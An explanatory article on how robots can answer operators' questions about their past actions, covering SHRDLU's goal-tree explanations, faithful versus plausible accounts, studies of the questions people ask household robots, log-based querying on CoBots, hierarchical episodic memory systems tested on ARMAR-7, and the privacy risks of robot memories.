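# Robots Explaining Their Past Actions in Natural Language: What the Answers Reveal and How Reliable They Are

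## What does it mean for a robot to explain what it did?

A robot explains its past actions when it answers a person's questions, in ordinary language, about what it did and why. The person asking is the robot's *operator*, someone who uses it, supervises it or is responsible for it, such as the owner of a household machine or the manager of a warehouse. The robot's *account* is what it tells the operator. Builders can produce accounts in different ways, so two robots may give the same answer but differ in whether that answer is connected to what caused the robot to act.

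In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2000) described what a good answer might look like. He imagined a future household robot whose owner asks why there are candles on the table. The robot consults its "simulation of house, owner and self" and replies that it put them there because its owner likes dining by candlelight and "it likes to please its owner". Moravec thought the robot could give this reply "honestly", and that further questions would reveal more of a simple mental life concerned only with the people and situations around it.

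The word "honestly" depends on the design Moravec had in mind. He sorted future robots into four generations by computing power. First-generation robots handle only the contingencies that their programs cover. Second-generation robots learn by reinforcement. Their programs offer alternatives for each step of a job, such as gripping from above or from below, and the robots come to favour those that have earned positive signals. The candle robot belongs to the third generation, which rehearses actions in a simulation before carrying them out. The simulation covers the shapes and weights of things, their proper places and purposes, and the goals, beliefs and preferences of people and other robots. The fourth generation adds abstract reasoning. A second-generation robot might set out candles just as reliably, because doing so had earned positive signals in the past, but it would hold no statement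 about what its owner likes from which to read an answer.

Moravec therefore assumed that the robot holds an explicit model of goals and preferences, and that it consults the same model to answer as it used to act. If one mechanism chose the candles and another composed the answer, the robot could give the same answer even if it had nothing to do with why the candles were chosen. The reply also makes three separate claims: that the robot put the candles there, that the owner likes candlelit dinners, and that the robot did so to please the owner. Moravec allowed for errors about the house and the owner, since the simulation is supposed to track outside events and adjust to them. For the motive, he relied on the robot simulating itself correctly.

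### A program that answered "why"

Almost thirty years earlier, a program answered questions of this kind in a much smaller world. Terry Winograd's *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971) presented the system, which became known as SHRDLU. It controlled a simulated robot, with a hand and an eye, that moved toy blocks and pyramids on a display screen while a user typed commands and questions in English. In the published dialogue, the user asks for a stack made of the two red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. The robot first has to move a small green pyramid off one of the red blocks.

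Some exchanges later, the user asks when the robot picked up that pyramid, and then asks "why?" The program replies "to get rid of it". The user keeps asking why, and the program gives a larger purpose each time, first "to clean off the red cube", then "to put it on a large green cube", then to stack up the three blocks. The program answers the last "why" with "because you asked me to".

The program could do this because it stored selected parts of its *goal tree*, the structure in which each goal branches into subgoals and, at the bottom, actions. When a procedure for one of the larger goals started, such as putting one object on another, it registered itself as the reason for any subgoals it called. When the procedure finished, the program created an "event" with a name, a starting time, an ending time and a reason, which was the name of the nearest stored event higher up the tree. Goals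 that came directly from the user's typed command had a special symbol in place of a reason, which the program turned into "because you asked me to". To answer "why", the program found the event, looked up its reason and put the result into English. To answer "how", it went down the tree and listed the subgoals, but for a goal at the lowest level it replied that it could not analyse how. Later builders turned such trees into a general method of explanation.

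These are good answers in Moravec's sense because the procedures that did the work also recorded the reasons as they ran. Winograd claimed only that the stored tree gave the system "some understanding of its own motives". When a question has a false premise, such as why the robot dropped a block that it never dropped, the program finds no such event and replies, "I can't explain a non-existent event."

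The record was incomplete, though, and the program reconstructed some of what it reported. It did not store every pick-up that was part of a larger job. It inferred the missing ones from the stored fact that the object had later been moved, as it did for the green pyramid. Some reasons were never recorded. The user had let the robot choose between a green cube and a pyramid, and Winograd remarks that it took a green cube with nothing on top. An event could store a goal, its times and its parent goal, but not why the robot preferred one option to another.

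SHRDLU's chain of "why" answers also could not go back further than the user's command. The program stored some facts about the user's tastes. After the user typed "I like blocks which are not red" and a further remark about pyramids, it could work out which objects in the box the user liked. But it did not use those facts in its "why" answers. No one told Moravec's robot to put out candles, so its answer has to end in a preference instead of a command.

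### Why a robot might need facts about itself

Winograd stored the events so that his program could answer questions about the past. The Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy argued that a robot would need this kind of knowledge for its own work, whether or not anybody asked. Like the philosopher Daniel Dennett in *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot*, he approached machine consciousness by asking what one would have to build. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, McCarthy (1995) took a program to be conscious of itself, for the purposes of AI, if it has certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes and state of mind. For example, a robot will often have to conclude that its memory cannot settle a question and that it must go and look. To reach that conclusion, it needs some grasp of what it does and does not know.

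*Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (McCarthy, 1995), a book review of the same year, lists in more detail the mental actions that a robot would need. They include keeping "a journal of physical and intellectual events" and observing its own goals, its intentions and how it arrived at its beliefs. According to McCarthy, a robot that knows what it intends to do can set aside possibilities that the intention makes irrelevant. He added that most of its important beliefs will come from reasoning that new information can overturn, so it has to know where a belief came from to revise it sensibly. An operator would also want to know these facts afterwards.

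McCarthy was writing about an idealised robot that stores everything it knows as sentences of logic and acts deliberately because it has inferred that it should. The reason for such an action is an inference, which the robot can store and report. He conceded that the pure form of this design is inefficient and that no program yet had the kind of self-knowledge he described, although some had components of it.

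A robot can have full access to its own state and still have no reason to give for what it did. McCarthy (2004), in *Notes on Self-Awareness*, observed that a program can have much greater powers of self-awareness than a human being, because its designers can let it read every component of the machine's state. Bryson (2009) similarly noted that a programmer can make a program report exactly which instruction it is executing. But a complete list of the values in memory when the robot lifted the candles, though accurate, would not help the owner understand why it lifted them. McCarthy recognised this difficulty in the same notes, where he held that basic machine states are the wrong terms for expressing what a robot knows about its situation. He preferred to work with things like intentions, which an agent can observe and which may last for years. A robot can observe its intentions only if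 some part of it functions as an intention.

McCarthy thought that a machine could also represent gaps in its self-knowledge. He wrote one formula for a machine that knows it will notice when its battery runs low, and another for a machine that knows it might not notice, perhaps because a sensor is broken. A robot that could report such a gap would be useful to its operator.

### Event, log, cause and account

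The word "explanation" tends to conflate four things involved in a robot's answer to "what did you do, and why?" The *event* is what actually happened, such as the candles going from the drawer to the table. The *log* is the time-stamped record that the robot's software writes while it runs. The *cause* is whatever in the robot produced the action. The *account* is the words that the operator hears.

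Any of these can differ from the others. If the arm completes its placing motion and the candle then rolls off the table, the log may well record a successful placement, which is correct about the motion but wrong about where the candle ended up. A log can also record every movement accurately but contain no reasons. Winograd's program kept a separate list of where each object had moved and when. With that list alone, it could have worked out where the green pyramid had been at any time, but it could not have answered "why?" An account may also match the log in every detail but give a reason that had no effect on what the robot did.

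An account is *faithful* when the reasons it states are the ones that produced the action. It is *plausible* when a listener finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. A faithful account can be incomplete. SHRDLU's answers were faithful, but they left out why the robot chose a cube. A faithful account can also rest on a false belief. If a robot sets out candles because its model wrongly lists candlelit dinners among the things its owner enjoys, then "I believed you liked them" is faithful because that belief led to the action.

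Suppose a robot learned to lay tables from thousands of recorded examples in which candles nearly always stood on white tablecloths. As a result, it learned to fetch candles whenever it sees a white tablecloth. When its owner asks why it put candles out, a separate language component answers, using a log of the arm's movements and general knowledge of what people like. It says the robot put them out because the owner enjoys candlelight. The owner does enjoy candlelight and finds the answer convincing, but the robot fetched the candles because of the tablecloth. It would fetch them again for a children's breakfast if the same cloth were on the table, and it would leave them in the drawer at dinner if the cloth were in the wash.

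The reply in this example is a *confabulation*, a sincere-sounding reason made up afterwards without access to the real cause and without intent to deceive. The language component has no information about the cause, so it gives the kind of reason that usually applies. For the reply to be a lie, some part of the robot would have to represent the tablecloth as the cause and then give a different reason to mislead.

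Human observers do much the same when they watch a machine from outside. The essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that scans its surroundings with a camera and fires a laser whenever the blue component of the image passes a threshold. Anyone watching would conclude that the robot's purpose is to destroy blue objects, and might go on to suppose that it was a surgical device for killing cancer cells marked with blue dye. The program contains the threshold but nothing about cancer, or even about objects. "It destroys blue things" is a handy summary that predicts the robot's behaviour up to a point. But the rule tests only the blue component, and white light contains plenty of blue, so a brightly lit white wall could also set off the laser. A robot that explained its actions by watching its own behaviour, as a bystander would, could make the same mistake.

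How easily a robot can do better depends a good deal on how it produces its actions. In *planned* behaviour, the robot holds a goal and works out steps towards it before or while it moves. Its software stores the goal and the steps as separate items, so the robot can in principle give a faithful account by looking them up, as SHRDLU did. In *learned* behaviour, a trained neural network, called a *learned policy*, maps what the robot senses to what it does without an explicit plan. Training has shaped the network so that its movements tend to succeed, but nobody wrote a goal into it that a program could retrieve, so a reason in words has to come from somewhere else. A single robot may combine the two, with a planner that decides to fetch the candles and a learned policy that moves the arm. Such a robot could give its owner a sound explanation of why it went to the drawer, but might have no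 comparable explanation of why it gripped the candles so hard that one snapped.

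## What could an operator ask, and what could the answers reveal?

Operators often want to know what a robot did while nobody was watching it. Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, developed the CoBots, which carry objects and escort visitors around a multi-floor office building. Marquart (2016) reported in *Complex AI Systems Explain Their Actions* that the robots spent so much time out of sight that Veloso's team began to wonder how their trips had gone.

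*Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (Veloso, 2017) lists seven questions that someone might ask a robot. Four are about facts of a past trip, including "What happened by the elevator?" and "Did you successfully escort Eric?" Two are about the robot's internal state and what it will do next. Only one, "Why are you late?", calls for a reason.

A CoBot could be late for different reasons. The robots have baskets but no hands, so they have to ask a passer-by to press the elevator button. If one robot finds a hallway blocked, the scheduling program can send another robot a different way. If a robot breaks down, the program gives its deliveries to the others. An operator who learns that a robot waited twenty minutes at the elevator might move its rounds to a busier time of day, but that wouldn't help if the delay came from a blocked hallway.

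### What a true answer needs

To answer different questions about the past truthfully, a robot must have stored, or be able to work out, different information. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) collects questions that people would ask household robots, including "Why did you throw away the milk immediately instead of asking me first?" An owner who comes home to find the milk gone could ask about it in at least five ways.

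*Factual* questions are about what the robot did, when and where, and how long it took. To answer them correctly, the robot needs a sufficiently detailed record of events. These questions also help expose the limits of its sensors. If the owner asks whether the carton was empty and the robot can't sense weight, it can report that it moved a carton but not whether there was milk in it.

With a *reason* question, the operator asks why the robot did something. A true answer must state what led to the action, such as a belief and a goal that the robot held at the time. If the robot replies that the milk had expired, the owner can check the carton and may find that the date is next week, which means the robot acted on a mistaken belief. If it replies that the owner told it to clear the fridge, the owner may realise that it misunderstood an order to wipe the shelves. "How did you know?" is a useful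 follow-up for finding out where the belief came from. The camera may have misread the date, or someone may have entered a rule that milk lasts five days.

In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025), the computer scientist Chad DeChant argues that explaining why an agent did something requires an accurate history of what it did. Episodic memory here means a store of the robot's past events that people can search and have retold to them. DeChant thinks it should include what the agent perceived and some record of how its goals and other internal states combined with those perceptions to produce actions.

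*Contrastive* questions are about why the robot did one thing and not another. The question about the milk is contrastive, and the expiry date does not answer it, since a robot could notice the date and still message its owner. A true answer must include the options the robot considered and what made it prefer one. Perhaps an instruction not to disturb the owner at work conflicted with the goal of checking before throwing food away. Or perhaps the robot always favours the quickest way to finish a job, a preference nobody intended to give it.

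The alternative an operator asks about also changes what counts as an answer. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes a self-driving car that brakes hard when another vehicle tries to merge in front of it. The car could have slowed down smoothly, or kept its speed, predicting that the other driver would yield. An answer to "Why didn't you slow down smoothly?" should address the distance available, while an answer to "Why didn't you keep going?" should give the car's prediction about the other driver.

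With a *confidence* question, an operator asks how sure the robot was when it acted. To answer accurately, the robot must report the estimate it made at the time. A new estimate, calculated that evening from a sharper photograph of the carton, would not show how sure it had been. The CoBots ask people for help when they are uncertain of their location or of which action to take, so an operator could ask how sure one was of its position when it went to the wrong office. If a robot answers that it was only 55 per cent sure of the date when it threw away the milk, its owner learns that it acts at that level of confidence and may want to raise the threshold.

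In a *conditional* question, the operator asks what the robot would have done if something had been different. No record of the day contains the answer, because the situation never arose, so the robot needs a way to rerun its decision with one thing changed. If it would have thrown the milk away without asking even if its owner had been in the kitchen, the owner's absence does not explain why it failed to ask. The owner of the robot that fetched candles because of a white tablecloth could ask whether it would have put them on a bare table, but only a test of the policy that controls the robot would give a reliable answer.

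### What people do ask

Wachowiak and colleagues collected their questions from 100 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person watched four or five short videos of robots doing household tasks and read two reports of what a robot had done while its user was out. For each scenario, participants wrote two questions about what they had just seen and two more general ones about the robot's task and behaviour. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how important it was to them that a robot could answer each question.

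The researchers removed 144 entries, mostly commands phrased as questions, which left 1,893 questions. One researcher sorted these into 12 categories and 70 subcategories. When a second person sorted a sample of 96, the two agreed on 79 per cent. The examples in the table come from the participants.

| What the question concerns | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 21.4% | "What kind of ingredients did you put in the salad?" |
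| Its abilities | 12.6% | "Can you do that faster?" |
| How well the task went | 10.7% | "Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat?" |
| Why | 9.8% | "Why did you bump into the bed?" |
| The state of the home | 8.1% | "Are there any foods that have expired?" |
| Time | 6.5% | "How long did it take you to tidy the room?" |
| How it knew something | 6.4% | "How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes?" |
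| Its mental states | 6.2% | "Did you enjoy the task?" |
| Possible problems | 6.1% | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" |
| How it decided | 5.4% | "How did you pick the lunchbox items?" |
| Future actions | 4.3% | "Will you dry the dishes after washing them?" |
| Technical details | 2.7% | "Do you need to be charged?" |

People asked far more about facts than about reasons. Only 28 per cent of the why-questions named an alternative, though Wachowiak and colleagues note that people may have one in mind even when they don't say so. For example, someone who asks why the robot chose the orange may be thinking of the other fruit on the table. Participants rarely asked directly about confidence. They asked what a robot would do if something went wrong, but mostly about problems in general, not about how a particular past decision might have gone differently.

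An operator who comes home at the end of the day is in much the same position as the participants who read the written reports. Of the questions about those reports, 36 per cent asked for details of what the robot did, compared with 16 per cent for the videos. A line such as "I picked up various items and put them back where they belong" leaves out which items and where. Such details made up 23.3 per cent of the questions from the 76 participants with little experience of robots and 15.7 per cent of those from the 24 with more experience, who asked more about possible problems and how the robot made decisions.

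The importance ratings are harder to interpret. Questions about possible problems rated highest, with an estimated average of 4.01, while why-questions rated second lowest at 3.58, just above questions about mental states. Yet *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021), a survey of the field, describes why-questions as probably the most difficult and the most important. The two averages differ by less than half a point, and no category averaged below 3.5. The videos also came from public demonstrations lasting about half a minute, and Wachowiak and colleagues would like to add scenes in which a robot makes an error or breaks a social norm. People may care more about reasons when a robot has surprised them, a hypothesis that *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) examines. Participants also never received any answers, so they could not learn which ones would have been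 useful.

### Beliefs, desires and causes

When people ask for reasons, they expect a particular kind of explanation. Maartje de Graaf, who studies how people interact with robots, and the psychologist Bertram Malle argued that people explain intentional actions by the beliefs and desires behind them, and unintentional events by causes alone. They proposed that robots should explain themselves the same way, because people already apply this scheme to robots.

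Thellman and de Graaf write in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* that a robot has to distinguish what it did intentionally from what happened by accident, and give the right kind of explanation for each. In one of the written reports in the Wachowiak study, the robot breaks a plate while cleaning the dishes. If an operator asks "Why did you break the plate?", the robot should give a cause, perhaps that the plate was wet and slipped. If it answered that it wanted to empty the sink, it would sound as though it had broken the plate on purpose. That answer would suit a question about something the robot did intentionally, such as "Why did you wash the plates by hand?"

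Other studies have found that people use this vocabulary for machines. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) found that some of the explanations people expected from robots referred to knowledge, such as knowing the user's temperature preferences, and others to desires or to things the robot had noticed. In *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025), participants rated explanations of driving that gave a purpose higher than ones that described what would have happened otherwise, whether the driver was a person or a computer. Participants judged the explanations' quality and trustworthiness, not their faithfulness.

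One objection is that the vocabulary may fit the machine badly. Thellman and de Graaf themselves note that robots perceive the world differently from people, who may not readily understand a robot's perspective. In one experiment, 155 people watched a video in which a person tried to trick Pepper, a humanoid robot, by moving a ball from under one cup to another while the robot looked away. Nineteen per cent attributed the robot's behaviour to a belief that the person was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf point out that robots arguably lack the working model of other minds needed to form such a belief. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, adds that people who credit a system with beliefs and desires may also assume that it will act rationally on them. Some explanations in the study of human-like appearance went well beyond beliefs and desires, including one that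 the robot was "fed up of being inside".

The usual reply is that such language can be useful without being literally true. On one reading of Dennett, talk of a robot's beliefs is a tool for predicting what it will do. Datteri (2025) observes that few studies have investigated whether people think robots really have minds. Papagni (2022), in *Explainable artificial agents*, accepts that artificial agents lack genuine mental states but considers it ethical to let people attribute intentions to them as long as the agents are obviously artificial.

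That reply is enough for someone who wants to predict where a robot vacuum cleaner will go next, but an operator investigating a mistake needs more. "I believed the milk had expired" is useful if the robot read a date from the carton, stored it and used it in its decision, because the operator can then check the reading. "I was fed up" doesn't help if nothing in the robot corresponds to it. The robot could also drop the mental terms and report that its camera read the 18 on the label as a 13, so the owner would know what needs fixing.

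### What the answers reveal about other people

Veloso's question about escorting Eric is meant to check on the robot, but a true answer also reveals where Eric was and when. In a home, the answer to "At what time did you receive the mail?" could reveal who was home to open the door. A robot's record of its day will also include the people around it, many of whom never agreed to appear in its answers.

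DeChant warns that one member of a household could use a robot's memories to spy on the others. Companies that sell or rent out robots could gather commercially valuable information about their users, and governments could demand the memories, or read them secretly, to look for forbidden political organising. He also wants people to be able to search memories in ordinary language, for instance to check whether an agent has ever done a certain thing. An owner could use such a search to find every time the robot dropped a plate, but could just as easily find every night a teenager came home after midnight.

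DeChant proposes that users should be able to understand an agent's memories, add to or delete them, and separate them from the rest of the system, but that the agent should be unable to edit them. Deletion would help an owner who regrets letting the robot see something. It would be less help to the other people in DeChant's household example, because the person spying on them may well control the memories. An owner could also delete evidence of a bad instruction.

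Care homes make the problem harder because many people come and go. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) points out that consent is rarely a one-time event there, since residents' cognitive abilities change, staff rotate and relatives visit. In the interviews reported in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), residents seemed willing to let a robot know about their hobbies and former jobs, but all the relatives disliked the idea of giving it information about the family. One participant was willing to disclose what they told the robot themselves, but felt differently about information someone else had given it.

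Builders can limit what the robot stores and whom it answers. For *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), researchers tested a robot with families and limited how many photographs it took. They processed data locally where they could, told the families when the robot would take a picture, and gave them switches to control its sensing. Some participants still found the robot intrusive. The researchers suggest letting families inspect what the robot has captured, but this would also show each person the data about everyone else, unless they could see only their own.

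## How does a robot keep a record it can answer from?

Most robots write a log, but developers use it mainly to find software faults. To answer an operator's question from the log, a robot has to turn the question into a search, find the right part of the log and put the result into words. Any of these steps can produce a wrong answer, even when the log is accurate.

### Putting a question to the log

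The CoBots' software modules send each other messages on named channels, called topics. *Interpretability of a Service Robot* (Perera and Veloso, 2018) proposed using the log of these messages as the robot's memory. A running CoBot exchanges messages on more than 50 topics 60 times a second, and the log keeps every message. At that rate, 50 topics would produce over ten million messages an hour.

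Perera and Veloso sort the messages into three levels. The execution level covers the robot's position, speed, battery voltage and sensor readings, the path it is following, and whether that path is blocked. The task level covers the current task, how long it has been running, how much longer it should take, and what comes next. The human-robot interaction level covers button presses, recognised speech, the number of people detected, and the questions the robot has asked.

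Searching all of this for every question would be slow, so the robot builds an index from two topics, one for its position and one for the status of its tasks. The index has one entry per task, filed by starting time. Each entry gives the type of task, details such as the object or destination, the time taken and the distance travelled.

The robot searches the index with a query made of an operation and some filters. MAX and MIN find the largest and smallest values, AVG gives the average, and SUM gives the total. COUNT gives the number of matching entries, CHECK tests whether there are any, and SELECT returns them all. The filters limit the search to a type of task, a place, an object, a person or a period, and specify whether the question is about time or distance.

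Suppose someone asks, "What was the total time you spent delivering something in the last three days?" A statistical model, trained on questions that the researchers labelled by hand, marks "total" as the operation, "time" as the quantity, "delivering" as the task and "last three days" as the period. It ignores the other words. The robot then looks up the marked words in a dictionary of meanings, which links "total" to SUM and "delivering" to the delivery task. Separate software converts "the last three days" into dates. On 31 October 2017, the query would be:

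SUM (quantity = time, task = delivery, start = 28 October 2017, end = 31 October 2017)

The robot picks out every delivery between those dates and adds up the times. With COUNT instead of SUM, it would report how many deliveries it made.

The dictionary starts empty. When the user uses a phrase that isn't in it, the robot asks what the phrase means and stores the answer. It also counts how often each phrase has had each meaning. If "the lab" has meant room F3201 nine times and another room once, the robot gives F3201 a probability of 0.9. It multiplies the probabilities of the operation and the filters to find the most likely query.

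To test the system, Perera and Veloso asked 20 people for questions about how long a robot had spent on its tasks and how far it had travelled. They received 140 and discarded seven that were ungrammatical or didn't fit any operation. The labelling model achieved an average F1 score of 0.84 on questions from people whose wording was not in its training data. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model assigns wrong labels or misses right ones. To test the dictionary, the researchers counted an error whenever the robot chose the wrong meaning or had to ask. By the end of the 133 questions, the robot was interpreting about five out of seven correctly without asking.

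These figures measure how well the robot understood questions, not whether its answers were true. The questions were also narrow. The Wachowiak study found that people ask household robots about much more than time and distance. None of the CoBots' operations returns a reason. When a robot is late, its log may show that something blocked its path, but the index leaves this out, so the robot couldn't answer an operator who asked "Why are you late?" If the operator asked "Did you successfully escort Eric?", CHECK could confirm that the index contains an escort task for Eric, but not that Eric was still following when the robot arrived. Perera and Veloso did have the robot add supporting figures to its answers so that users could check them.

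### One log, two stories

An operator may want to hear about a whole trip instead of a single number. *Verbalization* (Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, 2016) lets a CoBot narrate its routes with three settings. *Abstraction* controls the vocabulary. The robot gives map coordinates at level 1; angles, distances and times at level 2; left and right turns at level 3; and the names of rooms and corridors at level 4. *Specificity* controls the amount of detail, from one sentence for the whole route to one for every stretch of it. *Locality* selects how much of the route to cover, whether all of it, one building or floor, or the area around a landmark.

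Here is a short invented log of a delivery:

| Time | Entry | Metres since last entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:00 | Left office 4102 | 0 |
| 14:02:45 | Reached the elevator through the 4100 corridor | 31 |
| 14:09:10 | Left the elevator on the sixth floor | 0 |
| 14:09:40 | Passed the kitchen | 21 |
| 14:10:10 | Arrived at office 6210 | 18 |

At level 4, with full detail for the whole route, the robot would say, "I started from office 4102, then I went through the 4100 corridor, then I took the elevator and went to the sixth floor, then I passed the kitchen, then I reached office 6210." At level 2, with the least detail and for the sixth floor only, it would say, "I travelled 39 metres and took 60 seconds on the sixth floor."

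To produce either version, the program labels the points on the route, selects the part the listener wants and divides it into segments. It then fills in a sentence template for each segment and joins the sentences with "then".

Both stories are true, but neither mentions the six minutes and 25 seconds between reaching the elevator and leaving it. The sentences about landmarks can't express a delay, and the other story starts after the delay is over. If the operator chose level 2 for the whole route, the robot would report 70 metres in 490 seconds, which might prompt a question. The log can therefore contain signs of a problem even when the operator hears nothing about one.

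Rosenthal and colleagues generated narratives for 24 routes at all 36 combinations of settings. The detailed narratives averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the level of abstraction, and the shortest kind averaged 10 to 18. This showed that the settings worked, but the researchers did not test whether people found the narratives useful. They generated the narratives from route plans, and the method does not distinguish between a planned route and a completed one. If a robot planned to pass the kitchen but had to take a detour, it could still report passing the kitchen unless its software replaced the plan with the route it took.

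In *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*, Zhu, Perera and colleagues brought narration to a humanoid robot doing kitchen work. Later systems replaced the ready-made sentences with a language model, a neural network trained to produce text. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (2024) introduced one such system, RONAR, which turns a robot's varied sensor data into a running narrative to help people analyse failures. A language model used this way is a *narrator*, a component that writes the account of the robot's actions but did not choose them. It can describe events that no programmer wrote a sentence for, but it can also add details that aren't in the record.

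### A memory made of summaries

The simplest way to use a language model is to give it the robot's entire record and the question. *STaR* (2026), which presents a memory system for robots working over long periods, warns that this takes too much computing power and that irrelevant material leads models to invent things. Most recent systems therefore retrieve a small part of the record for each question.

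*Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues, 2024) describes H-EMV, a system that organises a robot's record as a tree. The bottom level stores the raw data for each moment, including camera images, joint positions, speech and the robot's current action and goal. The next level lists the objects in view and how they relate, such as milk on a table. Above that are events, such as grasping the milk, and then goals, such as bringing the milk to someone. A language model groups neighbouring goals and summarises each group, then groups and summarises the summaries, until a single entry covers the robot's whole history.

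To answer a question, a language model starts from the top entry and opens the branches that look relevant. If someone asks about Tuesday's breakfast, the model can open Tuesday, then the morning, then the breakfast entry, and close any branch that doesn't help. If the text doesn't contain the answer, the model can have another model examine the stored images.

Bärmann and colleagues tried this on ARMAR-7, a humanoid robot built at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. When one of ARMAR-7's skills calls another, the tree places the called skill under the one that called it, so grasping the milk appears under bringing it to the user. The robot can therefore look up why it grasped the milk, at least as far as the next goal up. SHRDLU linked its events to their goals in much the same way.

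Most of the testing used recordings of people controlling a simulated household agent. The researchers combined these into histories of up to 100 episodes, covering nearly two simulated months. When H-EMV had correct information about objects, speech and actions, it answered 48 per cent of questions fully correctly for histories of five episodes and 34 per cent for 100. It processed about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per question. A model given the whole text record at once needed about a million tokens for 50 episodes and answered 24 per cent of questions correctly, while H-EMV answered 37 per cent. The text of 100 episodes exceeded the model's input limit.

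H-EMV did much worse when it had to work out the objects and actions from video alone. For five episodes, only 9 per cent of its answers were fully right. Much of its accuracy came from the record of what the agent was doing, which a robot's own software can often supply as it acts. Descriptions based on images are less dependable. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives an example from ReMEmbR, a system that stores captions of what a robot sees, along with the place and time. ReMEmbR had captioned a water fountain as a "silver machine", and when someone asked for a soda machine, the robot went to the fountain.

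In a test of 30 questions about 3.3 hours of recordings from the real ARMAR-7, the best version of H-EMV answered 43 per cent fully correctly and 70 per cent at least partly correctly. The main advantage of its tree on this small test was that it needed fewer tokens. A different model that received the whole text record at once also answered 43 per cent fully correctly, and 53 per cent at least partly correctly, but it needed about 18 times as many tokens.

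### Learning what to forget

A tree that never loses anything keeps growing. Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, developed a successor, H²-EMV, that builds the tree while the robot works and deletes parts of it. Every entry has an expiry time:

expiry time = end of the event + default lifetime × level factor

The default lifetime might be 15 minutes for raw observations and one day for a goal. The level factor is 1 up to the level of goals, then 2, 4, 8 and so on for the summaries above, which helps broad summaries outlast the details beneath them. When an entry expires, a language model scores its relevance, and the system extends its life by that score times the default lifetime. Suppose ARMAR-7 finishes loading the dishwasher at noon on Monday. The entry for that goal expires at noon on Tuesday, but a score of 3 would keep it until noon on Friday. If the score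 is 0, the system deletes the entry. The model can also keep an entry forever.

The model bases its scores on rules in plain English, such as always remembering which arm the robot used to unload the dishwasher. It learns these rules from users. When someone asks about a deleted detail, they can tell the robot it should have remembered it, and a language model revises the rules. In the example instructions that Bärmann and colleagues published, the default is to forget anything that no rule protects. The system leaves a marker where it deleted something, so the robot can distinguish between having forgotten something and nothing having happened.

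To test the system, the researchers asked about details that had passed their default lifetime, told the robot to always remember such details, and later asked about a similar event. They used simulated histories and 20.5 hours of ARMAR-7 recordings, which they combined into five longer histories with 50 pairs of questions. The table shows the percentage of fully correct answers to the first and second questions of each pair. The simulated results are for histories of five episodes, and tree size is the number of entries at the level of goals and above.

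| Version | Simulation: first, second | ARMAR-7: first, second | Final tree size: simulation, ARMAR-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H²-EMV | 20%, 34% | 12%, 20% | 52, 232 |
| H²-EMV without learning from feedback | 20%, 14% | 8%, 14% | 44, 206 |
| Builds the tree as it goes, forgets nothing | 48%, 28% | 36%, 22% | 132, 460 |
| Builds the tree when asked, forgets nothing (H-EMV) | 58%, 44% | 32%, 44% | 95, 259 |

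The paper's summary reports that H²-EMV maintains accuracy with 45 per cent less memory and 35 per cent less computing at question time. It also reports that accuracy rises by 70 per cent on the second round of questions. This is a relative increase, from 20 to 34 per cent in simulation. On ARMAR-7, fully correct answers rose from six to ten out of 50.

The savings match the simulated comparison with H-EMV, in which H²-EMV's tree had 52 entries instead of 95 and it used about 9,400 tokens per question instead of 14,600. But H²-EMV answered 27 per cent of all the questions in that comparison correctly, while H-EMV answered 51 per cent. The claim about accuracy better fits a narrower comparison, on the second question, with a version that also builds its tree as it goes but forgets nothing. H²-EMV did slightly better than that version in simulation and about as well on ARMAR-7.

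The test was deliberately hard for H²-EMV, since the details behind every first question had already expired. Feedback clearly helped, because the system got worse in simulation without it. But feedback often failed to save the details. The system had still deleted all low-level records of the relevant event for 64 per cent of the second questions in the short simulated histories, and for 80 per cent in histories of 25 episodes. Deciding what to forget also takes about 3.4 million tokens per ARMAR-7 history, although the robot can do this work at night.

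Bärmann and colleagues then ran H²-EMV on ARMAR-7 for several weeks. They gave examples of its answers from this period but did not measure its accuracy. New events took 47 seconds on average to enter the tree, and up to 7.2 minutes when a lot was happening and the language model had to revise several levels. The robot answers from the latest finished version of the tree, which may not yet include an accident if an operator asks about it right away.

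### Records the robot fails to find

Retrieval errors, not deletion, were the main cause of wrong answers. When Bärmann and colleagues examined 20 answers from ARMAR-7 that H-EMV had got at least partly wrong, they found a retrieval problem in 19. Seven also had a problem with how the system had built the tree. Some summaries, such as "performed various actions", were too vague to help a model decide whether to open a branch. They found that most of H²-EMV's failures were retrieval errors too.

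In one case, someone asked about the last time ARMAR-7 had grasped the milk, and the model opened the entry for an earlier grasp. This kind of error can be hard to spot because the answer describes something the robot really did. Relying on a robot's statement that something never happened is also risky, since the search may have missed it.

In one conversation from the weeks of live use, ARMAR-7 gave inconsistent answers about the same event. A user asked whether it had reached the fridge, and it said no. When the user asked why not, it replied that it had not tried. The user then asked both questions together, and the robot said that its navigation had been aborted before it arrived and that the history did not give the specific reason. Bärmann and colleagues explain that the system runs a separate search for each question, so the answers may disagree. Only the last answer revealed the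 failed attempt and the gap in the record, so an operator who stopped after the second would have thought there was nothing to investigate.

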